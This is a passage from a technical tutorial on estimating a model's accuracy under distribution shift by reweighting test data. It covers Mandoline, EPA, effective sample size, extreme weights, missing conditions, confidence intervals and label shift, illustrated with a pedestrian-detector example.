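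Chen and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with two slices and 100,000 cases per dataset. With accurate probabilities, the correction helped most when the rules were moderately reliable. They did not use it in their main experiments on real data, so those results don't show how well it works when the probabilities are a tester's guesses.

### Mandoline on real data

In these experiments, Chen and colleagues gave the competing methods the internal features of a neural network and gave Mandoline the slices. The table shows the average error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points.

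| Task | Raw score | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | uLSIF | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (ResNet-50) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Toxic comments | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs, three answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Sentence pairs, two answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The first task was to classify faces as male or female. Chen and colleagues raised the share of blurry images from 1% to 30%. The classifiers were about 97.5% accurate on sharp images and 91% on blurry ones. Mandoline's only slice was the "blurry" label, and with a single slice it gives the same weights as counting and dividing. The low error therefore shows the value of knowing the right feature. In practice, nobody would tell the tester that only blur had changed.

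The second task was to detect toxic comments after a random change in how often the comments mentioned eight groups of people, such as women or men. All the weighting methods improved on the raw score, and the most accurate method was the classifier using neural-network features. Mandoline did as well with keyword rules as with human annotations. The rules detected mentions of men by matching words such as "man" and "men". The resulting estimate was within 0.10 points of the true accuracy.

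### Matching on the model's own predictions

The sentence-pair task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The labelled pairs came from SNLI, which has a single genre of text, and the target was MNLI, which covers many. Listing every difference between the two datasets is hard, so Chen and colleagues used slices based on the output of the model under test. They defined three slices by the model's answer and six by ranges of the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, is higher when the model is less certain.

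Across eight models, this reduced the average error from 6.2 to 3.6 points and the largest from 15.6 to 5.9. In some comparisons, the slices mattered more than the algorithm. When kernel mean matching used the slices instead of neural-network features, its largest error fell from 14.6 points to 5.9, the same as for Mandoline and for simply counting each combination of slices. But the largest error on the slices was still 15.7 points for the logistic classifier and 18.9 for uLSIF.

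Predictions are convenient matching features because they exist for every operational case, whatever the type of data. Matching on them gives the right score if cases with similar predictions have the same error rate in both settings. Suppose that a model is right on 95% of high-confidence test cases and 70% of low-confidence ones. If low-confidence cases make up 20% of the test set but 50% of operational cases, reweighting lowers the estimated accuracy from 90% to 82.5%. This corrects for the larger share of low-confidence cases, but not for any overconfidence in operation. If the model is right on only 85% of the high-confidence operational cases, its true accuracy is 77.5%.

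The results for individual models are consistent with this. One model trained on SNLI scored 89.5% on SNLI and 73.9% on MNLI. Mandoline estimated its MNLI accuracy at 79.9%, closing about three fifths of the gap. Another model scored 78.6% on SNLI and 84.6% on MNLI, but Mandoline's estimate was only one point above its SNLI score. Mandoline ranked the eight models correctly except for the order of the top three, whose true accuracies were within about two points of each other.

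Weights based on predictions also differ from model to model, so the same test case can count more for one model than for another. A tester comparing two versions of a detector may prefer slices based on the inputs, which give both versions the same weights.

### Which averages are enough

Amoukou and colleagues' method, Entropic Projection Alignment (EPA), uses the exponential weights derived earlier. Their mathematical theory describes which feature averages the weights must match for the weighted score to be accurate.

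Matching a feature's mean may not be enough. Suppose a feature equals −2 or 2 with equal probability in operation, and −1 or 1 with equal probability in the weighted test set. Both means are zero. Two classifiers that output "yes" above thresholds of −1.5 and 1.5, respectively, would agree on every operational case but disagree on every test case.

The theory measures such differences by discrepancy. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of models, such as all decision trees, and let $P^*$ be the weighted test distribution. Then

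$$\mathrm{disc}(P^*,Q) = \sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal H}\Big|E_Q[\ell(f(X),f'(X))]-E_{P^*}[\ell(f(X),f'(X))]\Big|.$$

This is the largest change in the disagreement between any two models in the class, and it involves no labels. In the example it is 1, the highest possible value. For losses that satisfy the triangle inequality, such as a 0-or-1 error, a standard result limits the error of the weighted score for any model $f$ in the class:

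$$|\text{error}_Q(f)-\text{error}_{P^*}(f)| \le \mathrm{disc}(P^*,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\inf_{f'\in\mathcal H}\big(\text{error}_{P^*}(f')+\text{error}_Q(f')\big).$$

To prove the bound, take the model $f'$ with the lowest total error on the two distributions. The error of $f$ in operation is at most its disagreement with $f'$ there plus the error of $f'$ there. The weighted test error of $f$ is at least its disagreement with $f'$ on the weighted test set minus the error of $f'$ on that set. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the bound in one direction, and swapping the two distributions gives it in the other.

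The matching features $\varphi$ are aligned with the class if every disagreement function has the form

$$\ell(f(x),f'(x)) = \beta_0+\beta^\top\varphi(x).$$

Amoukou and colleagues prove that matching the averages of aligned features makes the discrepancy zero, because the average disagreement under either distribution is $\beta_0$ plus $\beta$ times the average features, and matching makes the average features equal. Decision trees, for example, are aligned with a list of yes-or-no features, one for each region that a tree in the class could create. If the features represent each disagreement only to within $\eta$, the discrepancy is at most $2\eta$.

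Alignment is a stronger condition than a tester of one fixed model needs. That model's score is right if its own expected loss is a linear function of the features, as in the case where raking is reliable. Alignment has the advantage of depending on the class of models, so the tester can consider it without looking at any losses.

The remaining term, $\lambda$, is small only if a single model works well in both settings. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the two settings are incompatible. But $\lambda$ can also be large when the settings are compatible, because their theory treats the right answer as determined by the input. If outcomes are partly random, as with loan defaults, and even the best model errs in 10% of cases in each setting, $\lambda$ is 20 percentage points. The tester cannot estimate $\lambda$ without operational labels.

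### Ten bins per feature

Listing every region that a decision tree could create is impractical, so EPA uses an approximation:

1. Divide each feature into ten bins at its quantiles, so that each bin holds about a tenth of the cases.
2. Divide the model's predicted score into ten bins in the same way.
3. Find the exponential weights for which every bin has the same share in the weighted test set as in operation.
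4. Compute the weighted average loss.

Each set of ten shares sums to 1, so only nine of them need multipliers, and 24 numerical features plus the score require $25\times 9 = 225$. The bins capture differences in the tails that a mean would miss, but matching them does not ensure that combinations of features match. If light and rain were the engineer's only features and the score were left out, EPA would be the same as raking and give 6.9%. Adding the model's score can capture some combinations, because the model computes it from all the features together.

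### How EPA compared with its rivals

Amoukou and colleagues created 292 covariate shifts from datasets on income, credit and health. They split each dataset in two on one feature at a time, such as age above or below the median. They put all of the first part and 10% of the second in the labelled set, and used the rest of the second part as the target. The labelled set therefore always contains some cases like those in the target, and the correct weights are zero for labelled cases from the first part and equal for those from the second.

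The model tested was a set of boosted decision trees, and its loss was the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, grouped by how far the true loss fell or rose from the labelled set to the target. An unweighted estimate would be wrong by the amount in the column heading. SEES is designed for shifts in a few features and the outcome. Its C version uses continuous features, and its D version uses binned ones.

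| Method | Fell 7.5–14.9 | Fell 0–7.5 | Rose 0–10.6 | Rose 10.6–21.1 | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 77% | 6% |
| SEES-C | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 70% | 10% |
| SEES-D | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 79% | 18% |
| Classifier weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 76% | 17% |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.4 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 1% | 0% |

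EPA was the most accurate in three of the four ranges, and SEES-C was slightly better in the fourth. SEES-D detected a few more of the shifts that raised the loss, but it gave three times as many false alarms.

Kernel mean matching did worse than no weighting when the loss rose by less than 10.6 points. But it used a linear kernel, which matches only means, so the result is weak evidence about Gaussian kernels.

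In two further tests, the outcomes changed as well as the features. In the first, on joint shifts, Amoukou and colleagues split the same datasets and set the share of positive outcomes to 20% in the labelled set and 50% in the target. The second used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with the labelled set and target drawn from different states and years.

| Method | Joint: rose 8.2–14.6 | Joint: rose 14.6–20.9 | Joint: rose 20.9–27.2 | Joint: rose 27.2–33.6 | Census: rose 24.0–33.8 |
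|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| SEES-C | 5.7 | 2.9 | 12.7 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| SEES-D | 8.4 | 4.8 | 14.1 | 23.5 | 16.3 |
| Classifier weights | 12.8 | 9.8 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 16.7 |
| Kernel mean matching | 17.2 | 13.0 | 22.7 | 31.0 | not run |

SEES-C was again slightly ahead in one range, but EPA had by far the smallest errors for the largest shifts. EPA detected 98% of the harmful census shifts, compared with 84% for classifier weights. Every joint and census shift raised the loss, so these tests could not produce false alarms. An error of 5.5 points is also large for a tester deciding whether a system meets a target, even if the raw score would have been wrong by 24 points or more.

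EPA took 4.6 seconds on average in the covariate and joint tests, compared with 448 for SEES-C and 2.4 for classifier weights. Amoukou and colleagues report no error bars on the accuracy figures because a full evaluation took about a week per method. All the data were tables whose columns had a clear meaning, such as age or income. Sorting the values of each pixel in an image into ten bins would capture very little of what the image shows.

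### Learned representations for images and text

For images and text, a tester can take the features to match from a neural network. The network's internal layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and similar inputs usually get similar numbers. The tester can then match the averages of these numbers, their histograms or their kernel means. Amoukou and colleagues leave this extension of EPA to future work.

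The Mandoline experiments give mixed evidence on matching neural-network features. Weights based on such features gave excellent estimates for the toxic-comment data, but for the face data, two of the three methods that used them did no better than the raw score. The face features presumably contained some information about blur, but they also contained a lot of other information, which the algorithms also tried to match.

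How the network was trained affects which properties its representation keeps. A network trained to tell test cases from operational ones keeps whatever separates them, including a faint pattern left by a camera, which can make the weights extreme. Clivio and colleagues similarly criticize representations learned by classification, because the training rewards accurate prediction of the group, whereas weighting requires balanced features and overlapping groups.

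Features from the system under test have a different weakness, because they describe what the system responds to, and some errors happen when it fails to respond to something. If a detector's internal features barely change when a pedestrian is partly hidden, matching them will not correct for a rise in partly hidden pedestrians.

If a representation determines the density ratio, the second factor in the bias formula is zero, so there is no bias for any system, though the weights may be extreme. If it determines the expected loss, the first factor is zero, and the representation can ignore shifts that are irrelevant to the loss. Learning the second kind of representation requires data on losses, but Clivio and colleagues consider problems where researchers must find the weights before using any outcomes. They therefore train a neural network to learn a representation without them, and report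 competitive results on benchmarks for treatment effects. Those benchmarks do not test how well the method estimates the error of a fixed model.

### Choosing features after seeing the score

The engineer's estimate depends on the matching features, and several choices are easy to defend:

| Features matched | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Rain | 5.3% |
| Light | 5.9% |
| Light and rain, as separate totals (raking) | 6.9% |
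| All four combinations | 6.8% |

If the detector must miss no more than 6% of pedestrians, a manufacturer could try each set of features and report the estimate from matching on light. It would not need to falsify any numbers, and the weighted test set would match operation on the reported feature.

Trying features until the estimate looks plausible can mislead even an honest tester. Chen and colleagues added slices one at a time in an experiment on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. SNLI also contains such pairs, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first in only 1.7% of them, compared with half in HANS. The team moved 1% of HANS, or 300 pairs, into the labelled set.

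| Slices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reused words | 16.9 points |
| + signs of contradiction | 11.8 points |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 points |
| + the model's entropy | 5.9 points |
| + output of a classifier that separates the two sets | 0.6 points |

Chen and colleagues could see the estimate steadily improve only because they had the correct answers for HANS. Without those answers, a tester would see the estimate change at each step but could not tell whether it was getting more accurate. The last slice worked so well because the classifier perfectly identified the 300 added pairs, so the estimate was close to an ordinary score on 300 labelled cases from the target.

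Researchers who estimate treatment effects have a rule against such choices. Clivio and colleagues explain that the classical approach separates a study's design from its analysis, and that researchers settle the weights during the design, without looking at outcomes. A tester can also fix the features, the bins and the algorithm in advance, as with the kernel width.

Judging whether a feature affects errors requires looking at the losses, which are also used to compute the score. One solution is to split the labelled data at random, use one half to find the features that affect errors, and compute the score on the other. The engineer would then have only about 25 rainy-night images for the score, and those images would still carry 15% of the weight. The engineer could instead use an earlier detector's errors on images outside the test set to guide the choice of features, which would leave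 all 1,000 test images for the score.

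## Missing conditions and extreme weights

Reweighting cannot correct for a condition missing from the test set, even when it uses the right features. Suppose 5% of the fleet's driving is in snow, none of the 1,000 test images shows snow, and the other 95% has the same mix of light and rain as before. Driving without snow has a miss rate of 6.8% and contributes 0.95 × 6.8% ≈ 6.5 percentage points to the total. In snow, the detector might find every pedestrian or miss every one, so snow adds between 0 and 5 points. The overall miss rate therefore lies between about 6.5% and 11.5%.

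The same reasoning applies to any loss between 0 and 1. If a share $u$ of operation has no counterpart in the test set and $L$ is the expected loss on the rest, the operational loss lies between $(1-u)L$ and $(1-u)L+u$. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the missing conditions, since no choice of weights can do it. If the miss rate is at least as high in snow as in rain, where it averages 13% in operation, the lower end rises to 7.1%. Lowering the upper end requires assuming a maximum miss rate in snow, which is harder to defend without data.

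Chen and colleagues use the term support shift when the test set lacks inputs that occur in operation or contains inputs that do not. The missing inputs have no influence on the score, and the extra ones get a weight of zero, which wastes their labels.

A second labelled dataset may fill the gap. Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel (2022), in *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning*, combine several biased image collections to train a classifier, and the same idea applies to testing. If collection $k$ has distribution $p_k$ and supplies a share $\lambda_k$ of the pooled cases, the density ratio becomes $q(x)/\sum_k\lambda_k p_k(x)$, which is finite wherever at least one collection has cases. They assume they know how each collection was biased, but they have no operational sample, so they also need the collections to overlap. Without overlap, they could not tell from the data whether to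 mix two collections 10 to 90 or 90 to 10. The engineer can get the mix from vehicle records instead. But snow images from another fleet help only if the detector performs on them as it would on snow images from the engineer's own fleet.

### How the optimisation reacts to a gap

Exact matching requires the operational averages to lie in the convex hull of the test features, which is the set of averages that non-negative weights summing to 1 can produce. No test image shows snow, so every weighted average of the snow indicator is 0, and the operational target of 5% lies outside the hull. Raking would have to multiply by 0.05/0, and the dual problem of entropy balancing has no minimum, just as KLIEP's score had no upper limit.

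A solver that reports this failure does the engineer a service. Other procedures return weights anyway, and each of them in effect assumes a miss rate for snow:

| Procedure | Implied miss rate in snow | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio weights, direct score | 0% | 6.5% |
| Entropy balancing, stopped at its iteration limit | 2% | 6.6% |
| Density-ratio weights, self-normalised score | 6.8% | 6.8% |
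| Kernel mean matching, weights averaging 1 | 9% | 6.9% |

The density ratios of the test images average 0.95, and the direct and self-normalised scores handle the missing 5% as in the earlier snow example. The entropy-balancing row assumes an indicator for every condition except dry days, so a solver that keeps following the gradient matches the rainy days and both kinds of night and assigns the missing 5% to dry days. Kernel mean matching, with a kernel that counts only identical conditions as similar, adds 1.25 points to each of the four shares. Amoukou and colleagues project an infeasible target onto the hull before matching it. With ordinary Euclidean distance, this also gives 6.9%. All these estimates fall in the lowest tenth of the possible range, although snow is probably one of the harder conditions.

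Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, match averages while training a model. They note that exact constraints may be infeasible and suggest penalising mismatches instead. Like the tolerances described earlier, a penalty is sensible when the averages are noisy. However, both still give an answer when the remaining mismatch comes from a missing condition rather than noise, so the engineer should check the mismatch in each feature after weighting.

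The weighted totals can also match exactly when the test set is missing a combination of conditions. If it had no rainy nights, the engineer could still match 40% night and 30% rain by giving dry days 30% of the weight, rainy days 30% and dry nights 40%. The estimate would be 5.6% instead of 6.8%. The match would fail only if the totals made some overlap between night and rain unavoidable, as in a winter with 70% of each. Checking coverage therefore requires comparing combinations of features as well as the totals that the solver uses.

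### Effective sample size

Other conditions are present in the test set but rare, and the few cases that represent them get large weights. The effective sample size, which earlier sections used without deriving it, measures the resulting loss of precision. Kish's formula for it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ follows from assuming that the weights are fixed and every loss has the same variance $\sigma^2$. A plain average of $m$ cases then has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$. The two are equal when $m = n_{\text{eff}}$. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that $n_{\text{eff}}$ ranges from 1, when one case has all the weight, to $n$, when all weights are equal. In the original pedestrian example, without snow, the weights sum to 1,000 and their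 squares to about 1,381, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,381 ≈ 724.

This figure is too optimistic, because the losses vary most on rainy nights, where the weights are largest. For weights that average 1, the variance of the self-normalised score $\hat L$ is approximately $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i w_i^2(\ell_i-\hat L)^2$, which gives a standard error of 1.14 points. A random sample of 489 labelled images from operation would give the same precision.

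Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 report by Kong and identify several flaws. The derivation drops the losses, so one set of weights gives the same effective sample size for a metric it estimates well and for one it estimates badly. The derivation also ignores the small bias from self-normalising. The result never falls below 1, even when the score has infinite variance. People who run simulations accept these flaws because they often cannot compute the true variance. A tester who already has the losses should report the standard error calculated from them, and use Kish's formula mainly for planning, before anyone has labelled the images.

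*A comparison of Bayesian sampling algorithms for high-dimensional particle physics and cosmology* (2024) also describes Kish's formula as a heuristic without formal justification. It adds an alternative, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised weights, which is never smaller than Kish's value. For the engineer, the alternative gives 857, which is even further from 489 than Kish's value is.

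### What each extra feature costs

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that as the test set grows, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches

$$\frac{1}{E_P[w(X)^2]} = \exp\big(-D_2(Q\Vert P)\big),$$

where $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. They also prove that adding a feature never increases this limit.

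Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution in the test set and its mean is one standard deviation higher in operation. The density ratio is $w(x) = e^{x-1/2}$, and $E_P[w^2] = e^{-1}E_P[e^{2X}] = e^{-1}e^{2} = e$. With $d$ independent features that all shift this way, the second moments multiply to $e^d$, so the effective fraction is $e^{-d}$.

| Shifted features | Effective cases per 1,000 |
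|---|---|
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 135 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.05 |

These figures assume that the engineer knows the density ratio exactly, so a better estimation method would not improve them. With ten features, Kish's formula would still give at least 1 for any actual test set, which is more than 20 times the true limit. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting features or reducing dimensions before weighting. That advice suits features unrelated to errors, such as the camera model.

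### How many cases weighting needs

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), show that the second moment $E_P[w^2]$ also governs the error of the weighted score. For one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1 and known weights of at most $M$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_Q[\ell] \le \frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E_P[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

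With $M=3$, $E_P[w^2]=1.38$ and 1,000 images, the true miss rate is at most 9.7 percentage points above the score, at 95% confidence. Most of that margin comes from the bound allowing for a loss of 1 on every image. Replacing the second moment with the actual variance of the weighted losses reduces the margin to 3.5 points.

The largest weight matters less than the second moment, because $M$ appears only in a term that shrinks as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. Cortes and colleagues also give guarantees for unbounded weights if the second moment is finite. For a normally distributed feature, this requires the standard deviation in the test set to be more than $1/\sqrt2$, or about 71%, of the one in operation. When they trained classifiers with this ratio at 75%, weighting worked with moderate amounts of data, but at 30% the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training cases.

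They also describe a test distribution ten times narrower than operation, where the largest weight grows roughly as $n^{0.99}$. Its share of the total weight hardly shrinks as cases are added, so a few extreme cases still dominate the score.

The second moment can overstate the number of cases needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the threshold is roughly $e^L$, where

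$$L = E_Q[\log w(X)]$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of operation from the test distribution. If $\log w$ typically varies by $s$ in operation, about $e^{L+O(s)}$ cases are enough, while with $e^{L-O(s)}$ there is a substantial chance of a large error for some losses. For the shifted normal features, $L = d/2$ and $s = \sqrt d$. With 20 features, the threshold is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000 cases, give or take a factor of roughly 90. The second moment is $e^{20}$, or 485 million. It is so large because of huge weights that most test sets of realistic size never contain. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) cites this result to explain why the average error can be moderate even when the variance is infinite.

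Both figures grow exponentially with the number of shifted features, so matching a test set on dozens of features is impractical under either one. The engineer's four conditions are an easy case, with $L = 0.154$ and $e^L = 1.2$. These thresholds are only the number of cases at which weighting starts to work, and an estimate accurate to one percentage point needs many more.

### Weights that look healthy

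Large weights are easy to notice, but if a condition is so rare that the test set happens to contain none of it, the weights look normal. Suppose the test drives included snow, but in only 1 of every 10,000 images on average. A set of 1,000 images then has a 90% chance of containing no snow. If it contains none, its effective sample size is again 724 and no weight exceeds 3. But a snow image would have a weight of 0.05/0.0001 = 500, and including this weight in the second moment reduces the effective sample size to 38 per 1,000 images.

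Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this problem for the estimated variance of the direct score. For any tolerance, they give a sample size by which the estimate will probably have fallen below that tolerance at least once, whatever the two distributions are. That size is astronomically large, but in their example the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small and misleading at realistic sample sizes, up to a million.

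Chatterjee and Diaconis propose another diagnostic, the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. The engineer's value is 3/1,000, or 0.003. The two also give a counterexample to the diagnostic, in which half of operation consists of a single input that is extremely rare in the test distribution, and all the weights are equal until that input turns up.

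A heavy tail in the weights is another warning sign. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and uses its shape parameter $\hat k$ to measure how heavy the tail is. When $\hat k$ is above 1/2, the fitted tail has infinite variance and the ordinary effective sample size is highly unreliable. Replacing the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted distribution makes the effective sample size useful up to a $\hat k$ of about 0.7. If a feature is normally distributed and its standard deviation in the test set is a fraction $r$ of that in operation, the true shape parameter is $1-r^2$, which reaches 1/2 when $r$ falls to the same 71% as before.

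*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) relays a broader warning that diagnostics based only on weights miss information in the losses and in the locations of the cases. An engineer can also look for gaps in the test set by counting the operational images that have no similar test image. In the snow example, 200 of the 4,000 operational images would have none.

### What the remedies cost

The table shows the results of four remedies on the original pedestrian example, assuming that the weights are known and the measured miss rates are the true ones. The last column combines bias and standard error as the square root of the sum of their squares.

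| Remedy | Estimate | Bias | Effective sample size | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 0 | 724 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cap weights at 2 | 6.1% | −0.7 | 798 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Merge the two night conditions | 6.2% | −0.6 | 761 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Penalty of 0.05 in least-squares fitting | 5.7% | −1.1 | 876 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Label 100 more rainy-night images | 6.8% | 0 | 925 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

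Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit, as the cap $B$ does in kernel mean matching. Here it lowers the weight of the condition with the most misses, so the detector looks better than it is. This bias stays at 0.7 points however many images the engineer collects. In the training experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping changed nothing until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. For example, if an overconfident classifier gives rainy nights a weight of 9, a cap of 3 restores the right estimate, but the engineer would need another reason to choose 3.

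Like the relative density ratio, penalties bias the score towards the raw score. A small penalty can still be worthwhile when the test set is small, because noise is then a larger problem than bias.

Coarser features give several conditions the same weight. Cortes and colleagues sort the cases by weight, divide them into groups and give each case its group's average weight. Putting all cases in one group gives the raw score, while giving each case its own group keeps the original weights. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation on a training task, but a tester cannot do this without operational labels.

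The bias from merging conditions depends on how much their miss rates differ. Merging dry nights with rainy days, which have miss rates of 8% and 6%, changes the estimate by only 0.02 points, but it leaves the effective sample size almost unchanged because their weights were already similar. Conditions are good candidates for merging when their weights are very different and their miss rates are nearly equal, like the two camera models in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues favour coarse slices for this reason and point out that clipping and self-normalising do not address the cause of the variance.

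Only new labels reduce the total error in the table, and they have to come from rainy nights, since 100 more dry-day images would leave the standard error at 1.1 points. The engineer should choose the new images at random, because picking difficult ones would bias the miss rate for that condition.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval has to allow for chance in both datasets. One way to do this is the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing ones:

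1. Draw 1,000 test images at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. If the images come from continuous drives, draw whole drives.
2. Draw 4,000 operational images in the same way.
3. Solve for the weights again, using both new samples.
4. Compute the weighted score.

After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. An analyst who skips the third step and keeps the original weights treats those weights as known.

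With four conditions, a formula gives nearly the same answer. Let $q_g$ be the operational share of condition $g$, $r_g$ its miss rate, $n_g$ its number of test images and $N$ the size of the operational sample. Then

$$\text{variance} \approx \sum_g \frac{q_g^2\,r_g(1-r_g)}{n_g} + \frac1N\sum_g q_g(r_g-\hat L)^2.$$

The first term comes from the test images and gives a standard error of 1.10 points. The second comes from the operational sample and adds very little with 4,000 images, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 9.0%. With only 100 operational images, the total standard error would be 1.26 points. Keeping the weights fixed gives 1.14 points for both sample sizes, which is slightly too high for 4,000 images and too low for 100. In the theory of Amoukou and colleagues, the operational sample likewise affects the estimate only through the error in its feature averages.

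Rare conditions also disrupt the bootstrap. If the test set had only three rainy-night images, about 5% of the resamples would contain none, and exact matching would fail on those resamples. Discarding them would make the estimate look more certain than it is. The bootstrap cannot add snow images to a test set that has none, or correct the bias from clipping.

### When the test shows no failures

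Suppose the detector had missed nobody in the 50 rainy-night images. The weighted estimate would fall to 3.8%, and every bootstrap sample would have a miss rate of zero on rainy nights. But if the true rate were $r$, the chance of no misses in 50 images would be $(1-r)^{50}$, which is still 5% at $r = 5.8\%$. A miss rate of about 6% on rainy nights is therefore consistent with the data, and it would contribute 0.9 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

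If the whole test set had no misses, the weighted score would be 0% for any weights. The 95% upper limit would be approximately

$$\frac{3\,w_{\max}}{n},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight of any condition, since the worst case puts all the undetected failures there. For the engineer this is again 0.9%, three times the limit for 1,000 random operational images. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 90,000 images without a miss in the test set's current mix, compared with 30,000 random images from operation.

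*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for estimating small probabilities with known weights. If $p$ is the failure probability in operation, the expected number of failures in $n$ random operational cases is $np$. The condition is that the weight of a typical operational failure, divided by $np$, tends to zero. For the engineer, $np$ is 68 and the weights are at most 3, so the condition causes no difficulty. A detector with the same pattern of errors but a miss rate of 0.1% would have $np = 1$, and a single rainy-night miss would contribute three times the expected total.

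Beh and colleagues also point out that if each of $n$ test images has probability $q$ of being a failure, the test set contains no failures with probability $(1-q)^n$. Suppose a detector always misses people in wheelchairs, who appear in 1 of 2,000 test images on average. With 1,000 test images, there is a 61% chance that none shows a wheelchair user and the fault goes undetected. A deliberately difficult test set helps here, because including more of the conditions that cause failures raises $q$ and lowers the weights of those failures. The weights still correct the score for the unusual mix.

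### Diagnostics to report

A weighted score should come with enough information for readers to judge the coverage and the precision separately. For the engineer's fleet with 5% snow, the report could contain the following:

| Diagnostic | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of operation with no comparable test images | 5% (snow) |
| Largest mismatch in a feature after weighting | 5 points (snow) |
| Average density-ratio weight before normalising | 0.95 |
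| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.3% |
| Effective sample size | 724 of 1,000 |
| Standard error from the losses, without snow | 1.1 points |
| Images and misses in the most heavily weighted condition | 50 and 10 |
| Clipping or penalty | None |
| Miss rate without snow, with 95% interval | 6.8% (4.6%–9.0%) |
| Miss rate in all driving, allowing for any result in snow | 4.4%–13.5% |

If the engineer clips the weights, the report should also give the unclipped score. For continuous features, it should include $\hat k$ and the number of operational cases far from any test case.

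If the detector may miss at most 10% of pedestrians, it would pass based on the interval without snow, but the interval for all driving is too wide to tell whether it passes. Labelling 100 randomly chosen snow images would remove most of this uncertainty, because it would determine snow's contribution to the overall miss rate to within about half a percentage point, whatever the miss rate in snow.

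## When the same inputs no longer have the same outcomes

A test set can cover every condition of operation and still give a wrong weighted score. Weighting assumes that cases with the same matching features have the same distribution of outcomes in testing and in operation, and this cannot be verified from unlabelled operational data.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. Half of the test cases are positive, so the classifier flags 50% of the test set, and its precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, is 90%. In operation it flags only 26% of cases, and the tester wants to know its precision there.

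Under label shift, the classifier still flags 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, and only the share of positives, $\pi$, has changed. The share of cases flagged is $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.26$, so $\pi$ is 20%. Flagged positives make up 18% of all cases and flagged negatives 8%, so precision is 18/26, or 69%. Under covariate shift with the predicted class as the matching feature, flagged cases are as likely to be positive as they were in the test set, so precision stays at 90%.

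| Share of all cases | Test set | Operation, label shift | Operation, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive | 45% | 18% | 23.4% |
| Flagged, negative | 5% | 8% | 2.6% |
| Not flagged, positive | 5% | 2% | 7.4% |
| Not flagged, negative | 45% | 72% | 66.6% |

The operational sample shows only that the classifier flags 26% of cases, which is true in both columns. A larger unlabelled sample would measure that percentage more precisely but wouldn't help to choose between the columns. Without any assumptions, precision could be anything from 0% to 100%.

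Knowing whether the inputs cause the outcome, or the reverse, can help in choosing which kind of shift to assume. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, cite an argument that covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, while label shift suits predicting causes from effects. For example, pneumonia causes coughing. During an outbreak, people with pneumonia are as likely to cough as before, but a larger share of the people who cough have pneumonia. A classifier that uses coughing to predict pneumonia therefore faces something close to label shift.

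Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the classifier in the example must flag between 10% and 90% of cases, whatever the mix of classes, so a rate of 5% would rule it out unless sampling error explained the gap. More detailed outputs allow a stricter check. Suppose the classifier also marks some unflagged cases as doubtful, including 8% of positives and 20% of negatives in the test set. If 35% of operational cases are doubtful, no mix of the two classes can explain it. This check can never rule out covariate shift on the classifier's output, which is compatible with any shares of flagged and doubtful cases.

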